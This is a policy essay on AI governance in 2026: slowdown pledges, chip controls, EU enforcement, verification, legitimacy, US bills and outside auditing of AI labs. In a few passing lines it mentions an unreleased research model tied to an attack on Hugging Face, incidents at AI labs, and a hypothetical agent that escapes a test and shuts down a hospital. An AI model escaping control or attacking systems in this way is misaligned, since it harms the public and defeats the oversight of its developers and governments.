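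In September 2026, several heads of AI companies said publicly that they wanted to "pace the frontier". Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the industry must slow how fast it improves its most advanced models. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details needed work. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Amodei and Altman first committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, rather than to a slowdown. In the table's terms, this could raise *p*, but nobody has set *F*.

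The companies' calls for a slowdown deserve some scepticism, because a slowdown suits whoever is ahead. Competition law might also treat a private agreement to delay products as a restraint of trade, so the companies would probably want a government's approval first. But their complaint that none of them can solve the problem alone is reasonable. A company that paused for long could lose its place at the frontier while its rivals carried on, leaving the world no safer.

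### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Amodei accepts that this limits how far democracies can slow down, and he thinks the stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

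The objection is strongest against a long halt by one country. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Its supporters could reply that there is no point in winning a race to build something nobody can control. If they are right about the danger, Americans have a good reason not to build it, but an American halt doesn't stop anyone in China from doing so.

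The objection is much weaker against a limit that delays developers by less than their lead. If American developers were eight months ahead and spent two extra months on testing, they would still be six months ahead. They couldn't repeat this with every model, though, unless China's developers slowed down as well. Other limits, such as properly isolating a test environment, take very little time.

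Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is behind the United States in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. That makes Americans reluctant to slow down and gives China little reason to accept a freeze that would leave it in second place.

### Models that anyone can download

Limits on closed models become much less effective once someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan still described the gap as only months. Such estimates rely on standard tests, which developers can train their models to pass, so the real gap may be wider. Even so, keeping a model closed probably delays the spread of its abilities by months rather than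 decades.

Nobody can recall a model's weights after they are published, because they are ordinary files that can be copied. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on a portable hard drive. A court can order a website to delete the files but cannot find every copy. Users can train away the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot make them install a safer version.

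The best time to set limits on an open-weight model is before publication. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue more generally that people control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent it. A government could require developers to test a model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them, and to delay publication while software companies fix the flaws the model can exploit. The EU's AI Act excuses open-weight models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

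A government can enforce limits on open-weight models only against publishers it can reach. If a developer in China publishes a model, a criminal in Ohio can download it regardless of American law. Such limits therefore mostly give defenders more time to prepare.

### What chip controls can do

AI chips are easier to control than weights because nobody can copy them like a file and Nvidia supplies most of them. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, so a shortage can delay a developer or raise its costs. A shortage does much less to stop people from using a finished model. For example, the 400-billion-parameter model would fit in the memory of a single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips.

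American policy on chip exports has been inconsistent. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few chips because it was trying to make its own.

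Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore, shows how chips might get around the controls. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, a digest of other outlets' reporting. American officials suspect that Megaspeed also helped move restricted chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba denies that its Singapore unit diverted chips. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation but has not charged anyone at the company.

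The investigation began in 2024. In May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and a month later Nvidia stopped selling to it, as Raj recounts in *Explained*. The department did not put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026, eighteen months after it asked for the records. By then, a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive had made the case front-page news. The listing doesn't recover any chips.

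Experts disagree about how much the listing will do. McGuire argued that it would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because a Taiwanese company makes most of them and the department left out a designation that covers foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that another rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. On that view, the listing matters because officials now refuse Megaspeed licences by default. Malaysia also said it would tell its data centers not to serve the listed companies, an order American officials could not have given themselves.

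Chinese developers can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting them abroad. The Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November. Since 19 November, exporters have also needed a licence to send high-end AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary. Nvidia will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where their chips are, which could reveal smuggling sooner.

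Chip controls also have drawbacks. China threatened countermeasures in November and can restrict exports of critical minerals such as gallium and germanium, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Controls also encourage Chinese companies to make their own chips. Bessent thinks they are probably many years behind, but if they catch up, the United States will lose this means of control.

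### Europe's first months of enforcement

The EU can regulate foreign developers because they want to sell to Europeans. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The office can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

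The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. A rich company might accept such a fine as a cost of staying ahead, so the power to keep a model off the market is probably the stronger deterrent.

The AI Office first used its powers in late August, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates this to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates it to 29 August. In some requests, the office asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The European Commission has not named the recipients, but they reportedly include developers of some of the most advanced models. The office sent other requests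 to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

By October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described the failures at AI laboratories as the rules' first test. No fine or formal case against a model developer seems to have become public by early December. Regulators normally ask questions before they punish anyone, so this isn't a failure in itself. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. SaferAI had urged the European Commission to use its powers early.

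The European Commission has a political reason to hesitate before enforcing the AI Act. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Most leading AI developers are American, so a serious case under the AI Act could provoke the same response.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, so they may not cover an unreleased research model like the one involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027.

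### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for AI incidents. China's foreign ministry confirmed both, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

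Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. That would be an important limit, but it appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would also create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start.

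The incident channel is the most practical of these plans. It could stop an accident from turning into a conflict, though it wouldn't prevent the accident itself. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing would need to know quickly that this was not an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. California already requires such reports, but Congress has not yet passed the FRONTIER Act, which would require them nationally.

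### Inspecting missiles and inspecting data centers

Rivals have verified each other's promises before. In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides exchanged lists of their missiles and sites. Inspectors checked the lists, visited at short notice and watched the destruction of 2,692 missiles. American inspectors also kept constant watch outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years. They could X-ray containers leaving the factory because it still made a permitted missile that partly resembled a banned one.

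Some of this would be easier with AI. The largest data centers are hard to hide, and the few manufacturers of AI chips can count how many they sell. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that the chips store occasional snapshots of the model they are training, so that inspectors could check whether the snapshots matched the developer's account of the training.

Verifying limits on AI would be harder than verifying limits on missiles in other ways. A missile has an obvious purpose, but the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions, and a data center looks the same from outside in either case. Destroying a missile reduces the stockpile by one, but a deleted model may still exist in other copies. An inspector who sees enough of a training run to verify it may also learn how to reproduce it. The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missile,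 so finding a single one proved cheating. Inspectors would have nothing so definite to look for if countries promised to improve models more slowly. A ban on training runs above a certain size would be easier to verify, at least at known sites.

Inspections of AI would also have to be fast. Nobody can fine the United States or China, so the main penalty for cheating is that the other side starts racing too. Suppose the scores in the payoff table apply to the two countries, and one of them races secretly for a share *d* of the agreement's term before the other notices. After that, both race. The cheat's average score is:

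4*d* + 1(1 − *d*) = 1 + 3*d*

An honest country gets 3 points, so cheating scores lower if the other side notices within the first two-thirds of the term. But some people think even a short lead in AI could be decisive. If racing alone were worth 20 points instead of 4, the cheat would average 1 + 19*d*, and the other side would have to notice within about the first tenth of the term, or about ten weeks in a two-year agreement. Yearly visits would be far too infrequent, so inspectors would need to watch the data centers continuously, as they watched the factory at Votkinsk.

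## Who has the right to set the limits?

A developer's obligation to obey a limit depends on whether the people who set it had legitimacy, the right to make rules that others have reason to accept. Constant inspection could show whether the developer was obeying the limit, but it couldn't establish that obligation.

Legitimacy is different from both power and expertise. A burglar with a gun can force a family out of its house, but the family has no duty to obey him. A heart surgeon may know far better than a patient whether the patient needs an operation, but has no right to operate if the patient refuses. Similarly, a frontier developer's engineers know more about its models than any senator does. The senator therefore has good reason to listen to them, but their knowledge gives them no authority over the people who will live with the models.

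### Three grounds for authority

One ground for authority is *consent*, which means a government may bind people because they agreed to it, or at least because they can choose and remove its members. Few citizens have explicitly agreed to be governed, so some defenders of this view say that people consent by staying in the country. David Hume replied in 1748 that this is like saying a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule because he doesn't jump into the sea. Elections partly meet this objection by giving people a regular chance to replace their rulers, but people who are affected by a law and cannot vote don't get that chance.

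Another ground is *fair and public procedure*. People are more willing to accept a decision that goes against them if the authority treats them neutrally, hears them and explains the decision. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses this finding to propose three principles for AI rules. Institutions the public already regards as authoritative should make the rules and explain them in a form local people can follow, and an impartial reviewer should be able to correct mistakes. Abiri doesn't require an explanation of every output. A short letter giving reasons for a serious decision would often be enough.

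The remaining ground is *good results*. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if people act better on their own reasons by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. Pilots obey air traffic controllers because doing so prevents collisions that pilots could not prevent alone. With AI, though, many of the results lie in the future, and people disagree about which ones matter.

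These grounds can conflict. An official who blocks a dangerous model overnight may get a good result without a vote, a hearing or a published standard. Democracies tolerate this in short emergencies, partly because an elected politician has to answer for it afterwards.

Writers also disagree about what legitimacy is. Abiri defines it as a widespread belief among people that those who hold power over them use it rightfully. Researchers can measure that belief, but a popular tyrant would count as legitimate under this definition. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, asks instead whether an institution justifies its decisions in terms that the people subject to them could reasonably accept.

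Rost rated six ways of governing AI, from the oversight of sentencing software to AI companies' voluntary commitments, on legitimacy and five other criteria. Legitimacy was strained more consistently than the ability to correct or halt a system. It was strained even for the sentencing software, a simple statistical program whose maker kept its method secret. Rost designed the test and was the only rater, and offers the pattern only as a hypothesis. It is plausible, though, because making a system easier to halt does not establish who may halt it.

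### Companies that govern

Companies already set most of the limits that AI users encounter. The best case for letting them do so is that they know their models, can change a rule within hours, and serve customers who have accepted their terms and can leave. But a customer with only a few suppliers, none of whom will negotiate, is rather like Hume's passenger, and someone rejected by a hiring program hasn't accepted any terms.

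Some companies have imitated public institutions. Meta set up an Oversight Board that works like a court and publishes reasoned decisions about what users may post. Abiri accepts that such procedures make decisions less arbitrary, but argues that they can justify only how Meta uses its power over public speech, not its right to hold that power. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a model on the results, but it had chosen the question and could have ignored the answers.

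A company's limits can also restrain a government. In early 2026, the US defence department wanted to be able to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued in March.

The department had the better claim to decide what the military does if that claim rests on consent, because voters elect the president and Congress but not Anthropic's executives. Anthropic's best reply is that it was refusing to sell a particular service, not making a rule for the country, and that the department could buy from somebody else. This reply is weaker when there are fewer suppliers. Even if the department was entitled to choose another supplier, that didn't necessarily entitle it to penalise Anthropic. A court can decide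 whether the designation was lawful, but how much autonomy a weapon should have is mainly for Congress to decide.

### An order that disclaimed licensing

The president can act quickly, has access to secret intelligence and has won a national election. The events of June 2026 tested the limits of these advantages.

On 2 June, President Trump signed the order on AI and cybersecurity that followed the alarm over Mythos. It directed agencies to develop a framework under which developers could give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, the order states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

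The restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed within weeks. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes those on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as export controls, which the administration lifted about a month after the order. Export controls fall under a separate legal power, so the order's disclaimer did not prevent officials from using them.

Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, argued in Hyperdimensional that the result was effectively licensing. He reasoned that officials would refuse every request because they had no standard for deciding when a model was safe. He added that any future standard might not be public, since the voluntary testing programme was classified. The government was also short of experts. Senior officials had fired a new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within days of his appointment.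 CAISI is the Commerce Department office that works with developers on testing.

Ball thought the security fears were justified but objected to the cost of uncertainty, since developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release. He also argued that a developer can improve its safeguards only by seeing how large numbers of people use the model. His essay begins with a notice that it does not represent OpenAI's views, which suggests a connection to a company with money at stake.

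His description fits Fable well, because Anthropic could not simply refuse. Whether it fits GPT-5.6 is less certain, because OpenAI was apparently complying with a request. But a request from a government that has just withdrawn a rival's product is hard to turn down. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford still thought that a formal licensing law would in effect write the administration's existing approach into statute (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

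Licensing doesn't have to work like this. By early 2025, the Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. Manufacturers must supply evidence that any qualified person could review, and the agency's advisory committees meet in public. Rost rates its legitimacy as adequate and its accountability as strong. In June 2026, by contrast, companies had no published criteria to meet. The White House sent draft standards to frontier developers in July but had not published any by the end of the month.

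The restrictions may have helped by giving hospitals and banks time to repair their software, but nobody has shown that they did. Their main defect was procedural. An official who doesn't have to state a standard can favour one company or change his mind, and nobody can prove it.

### The administration's case against binding limits

The Trump administration argues against binding limits. Trump sees AI as critical to competing with other countries and as a driver of the American stock market, according to the Associated Press. He has encouraged the industry to police itself and signed a voluntary agreement with six of its leaders in September. House Speaker Mike Johnson says Congress should not rush AI legislation.

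Trump also distrusts the executives who ask for regulation. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that on 14 September he asked on Truth Social when business leaders had ever called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and that he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

The Trump administration argues mostly from results. If strict rules slow American companies and Chinese ones overtake them, the rules could leave Americans poorer and less safe. The administration can also claim voters' consent, since the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI and Trump won the election.

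His suspicion of the executives is reasonable, because large companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. But the same suspicion should apply to their motives for policing themselves. The claim about a hoax concerns AI taking over the world, so it doesn't address fears of cyberattacks. And the administration did impose limits in June, when it was worried enough. Its actions therefore support a narrower position than its statements do, which is that officials should be free to act in an emergency without a standing law telling them how.

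### Who could block a model

Congress has the strongest claim to make a standing law, because voters in every state elect its members and its debates are mostly public. By early December, there were four bills that would have let the government block a frontier model.

| Bill | Who would test models | Who could block one | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Secretary of Commerce | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
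| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside companies | Secretary of Commerce | Unacceptable danger, with emergency powers for serious and immediate danger |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | No release without approval |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA) | The government, if the developer ignores the NSA's recommendations | Help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons |

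The bills differ most in what happens if officials do nothing. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a model needs approval, so a slow regulator could keep a safe one off the market. The American AI Security Act gives the NSA 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and lets the developer go ahead if the government misses the deadline. That would have answered Ball's complaint about endless refusals, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by falling behind. A deadline is useful under either approach, because it forces officials to decide and gives the developer a decision to challenge.

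The grounds for limiting a model matter as much as who sets the limits. According to MeriTalk, the NSA's review would look for weapons and hacking abilities. A model with neither might therefore pass even if it tended to escape its developer's control.

The SAFE AI Act is much broader. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline in November and then a draft. The bill would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. They consider the bill the strongest of the three they compare, but their comparison does not include the American AI Security Act.

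The bill would give CAISI enormous discretion. How fast AI should improve is a question about jobs, military strength and acceptable danger as well as engineering. If Congress lets CAISI decide without saying what the speed limit is for, voters won't know whom to blame for the decision. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would wait 18 months. Until then, the government might again be able to stop models before it had published the standards for judging them. However, the sponsors promise due process, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and the emergency power is for serious and immediate dangers.

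Companies are trying to shape these laws. On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an outline for legislation that would let the government block unsafe models and might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence outright, replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Elected representatives should choose between a wait and a ban, though Amodei's expertise makes his outline worth reading.

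Representative Pramila Jayapal wants to give the public a say in how AI companies are run. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her plan, under which any AI company worth at least $1 billion would need Congress to approve its right to operate and renew that approval every ten years. Company boards would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate. American legislatures used to charter companies one at a time, but they moved to general rules in the nineteenth century, partly because individual charters encouraged favouritism. Jayapal's framework also doesn't define "AI company", which matters here because the definition would determine which companies needed a charter.

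Congress's main defect is that it is slow. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, in June and split it into 11 bills because up to eight committees had jurisdiction over parts of it. The bills sent to the House science committee cleared it in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

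If a blocking power became law, companies would probably challenge its use in court. Courts are good at procedure, because they hear both sides, give reasons and allow appeals. But they can act only when somebody sues, and judges often can't assess the technology. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a sentencing program's scores even though the court could not check the secret method behind them. It required written warnings and said a score must not decide the sentence. These rules protected defendants a little, but defendants still could not find out how the program had scored them.

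### Fifty rulebooks or one

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law can override state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. The best argument for pre-empting state AI laws is that people should consent to the rules that govern them. Training one model for California and another for Texas would be expensive, so California's rules may in practice govern Texans, who cannot vote there. The administration's argument is more about cost and competition with China. An executive order in December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones", as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) quotes it.

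The best argument for letting states set the limits is that their governments are elected too, and had passed laws while Congress had not. Overriding those laws before a federal one exists would leave no rules in force. A president also cannot repeal a state law. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

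So the order relied on lawsuits and funding restrictions. The Justice Department set up a task force in January to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was supposed to identify "onerous" laws by 11 March and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them, but by June it had not published its evaluation. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia had objected by then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

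Obernolte and Trahan tried to do the same thing through legislation. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they argued for a single framework that would protect Americans and support innovation. Their June draft would have overridden state laws on how developers build models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. It would have displaced, for example, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The conservative Republican Chip Roy called pre-emption a "non-starter". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good.

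Since then, the argument has moved to whether a federal law should be a floor, which states can exceed, or a ceiling, which they cannot. If the law gave companies 15 days to report an incident, California could require a report within one day under a floor but not under a ceiling. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have stopped states from adding duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. A Senate draft in September still combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Trahan's revision in November turned the FRONTIER Act into a floor. As of 4 December, none of the FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR bills would override stronger state laws.

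A floor doesn't remove the problem for Texans, because the strictest large state can still set the rule for everyone. How much this matters depends on the rule. Texans lose very little, and may benefit, if California demands faster incident reports, but they would have a much stronger complaint if it banned the training of frontier models.

### What voters have asked for

Americans broadly want more AI regulation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026 in which 65% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 77% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans. In November, 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. Democrats won at least 259 seats in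 the House and 56 in the Senate.

Lau and colleagues write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy. If so, the mandate is vague. The exit poll asked about AI and data centers together, so a voter angry about electricity bills and another afraid of extinction would have given the same answer. Congress also can't tell from the answer "too little" whether to license models or require off switches. And the new majority cannot override a Trump veto by itself, because that takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate.

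A citizens' assembly can produce a more considered answer than a poll. Organisers choose members of the public by lottery, and the members hear experts and debate the issue before making recommendations. Ireland asked an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair to consider its constitutional ban on abortion. The assembly recommended replacing the ban, and in 2018 about 66% of voters voted to remove it.

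The method would suit questions about values, such as how much risk to accept for faster medical research, better than questions such as where to set a compute threshold. Its main defect is that nobody elected the members or can remove them. The organisers can also influence the outcome by choosing the questions and experts. Ireland dealt with this by leaving the final decision to a referendum, but that came about thirteen months after the assembly's vote, long enough for several new frontier models to appear.

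### People with no vote

None of this helps people outside the United States, who make up about 96% of the world's population. When GPT-5.6 went only to selected American companies, staff at a hospital in Kenya who wanted to use it to check their software for flaws could not vote against the officials responsible. Some political theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Taken literally, this would give foreigners a vote on nearly everything a large country does. But the case for giving them a say is stronger when they have come to depend on a service that another government can withdraw.

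The American government can answer that its first duty is to its own citizens, and that limiting dangerous models also protects Kenyans from cyberattacks. That may be true, but this argument rests on the limit's results, and Kenyans have to trust American officials to predict those results.

Foreign governments have some alternatives. The EU can set conditions because developers want to sell to its 450 million people. A smaller country can run open-weight models on its own computers, where no foreign official can switch them off. But the country still depends on someone abroad to publish the next version.

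International bodies have the best claim to represent people across borders, though an imperfect one. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people have the same vote as India's 1.4 billion, and many governments that vote there never won a free election. The bigger problem is that the more inclusive bodies have little power. The General Assembly's scientific panel on AI can advise but cannot order a company to do anything. The Security Council can issue binding decisions, but the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, can each veto them.

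Better procedures would be easier to achieve than a global vote. The United States could publish its criteria for restricting model exports, give reasons when it refuses a foreign buyer, and let the buyer ask for a review. The Kenyan hospital would still have no vote, but it would know what it had to show and where to appeal.

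## Who checks the companies that build AI?

No American official yet has a standing power to block a dangerous AI model, so the companies that build the models still do most of the checking. This has advantages. Developers know their models, can change a rule within hours, and can test a model before anyone outside the company has heard of it. Legislators are much slower. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), Yoshino and Lemos recount that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants both new laws and better self-regulation, has compared talking to regulators with talking to Treebeard, the ancient creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

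The main weakness of self-regulation is that a company can change its own promises.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic published a policy promising to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. On 24 February 2026, it adopted a new version without that promise. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic said it dropped the pledge mainly because a pause by one company could make the world less safe. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones could no longer study the most advanced models. Anthropic also said that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model was dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.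 In place of the pledge, it promised regular reports on its models' risks and a public plan for improving its safety work.

These reasons are serious, because a company that kept a pledge nobody else had made might well lose its influence and achieve nothing. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and it dropped the pledge when keeping it might soon have become expensive. The public had no way to object, because nobody outside the company was a party to the pledge.

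A company can set up an internal body to hold it to its commitments. At Anthropic, for example, directors appointed by the Long-Term Benefit Trust hold a majority on the company's board. But Yoshino and Lemos point out that the agreement governing the trust is secret, that trustees serve for only one year, and that shareholders have little-understood powers to override them.

Executives can also reorganise an internal safety team, as OpenAI reportedly did in August with its Preparedness team. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026).

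### Six questions about an outside check

At NASA, a separate team checks any software whose failure could endanger astronauts, and it has its own managers and its own budget. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this as a model of independence. Six questions help to judge how close a checker of AI companies comes to it:

- *Who appoints the checker?* A company that chooses its own can pick one it expects to be gentle.
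- *Who pays?* In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen had approved accounts that hid Enron's debts, and both firms collapsed.
- *Who can dismiss the checker?* Yoshino and Lemos recommend fixed terms, removal only for good cause, and funding that the company cannot take back.
- *What can the checker see?* Someone who sees only the finished model can't tell how the company trained it or what it does in internal use.
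- *May the checker publish?* A company can ignore a private warning more easily than a public one.
- *Can the checker stop anything?* An evaluator tests a model, and an auditor compares a company's claims with a standard. A supervisor can also order the company to act or stop.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the checker examines | Can the checker stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
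| Evaluators inside Anthropic (METR) | Anthropic | METR takes no payment but uses Anthropic's access and tokens | Most internal information about risk, but not model architecture | No |
| Evaluators inside OpenAI | OpenAI | At least two of the four groups take no payment | Selected models, tests and records | No |
| White House accord, with auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Each company | Each company | Whether the company's internal controls work | No |
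| California's SB 813, as introduced | The developer, from a list of licensed certifiers | Probably the developer, through fees | Whether a model meets the certifier's standards | No, but it can refuse or withdraw a certificate |
| California's proposed auditor registry | The company under audit | The company under audit | Whatever the audit covers | No |
| Illinois's audit duty | The developer | The developer | Whether a large frontier developer complies | No |
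| Meta's Oversight Board | Mostly the Board, though Meta helped choose the first members | Meta, through a trust | Meta's decisions about users' posts | Yes, it can make Meta remove or restore a post |

The Oversight Board is the only checker in the table that can give a company orders. It has issued more than 200 binding decisions on posts. Meta may reject the Board's broader recommendations, but by the Board's own count, Meta has fully or partly adopted about 75% of more than 300. Yoshino and Lemos, who sit on the Board, think AI developers should set up something similar. Meta's compliance is weak evidence that this would work, because restoring a post takes Meta almost no effort, while halting a training run could set a developer's work back by months.

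Two California bills were meant to make private checkers more trustworthy. SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would get some protection against lawsuits over injuries. That would encourage developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, much as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This could expose dishonest auditors, but auditors would still depend on clients for fees.

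Illinois requires large frontier developers to undergo outside audits. A developer that dislikes its auditor must still be audited, but it can hire a different auditor next time.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of checks. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team confirm that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the process.

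The accord is voluntary, although Trump called its standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. It has no common auditor or test method. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards. They know the technology, so they could write good standards, but they may also have a reason to make them lenient because the standards will apply to them.

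On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It met the companies on 3 December and set some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance.

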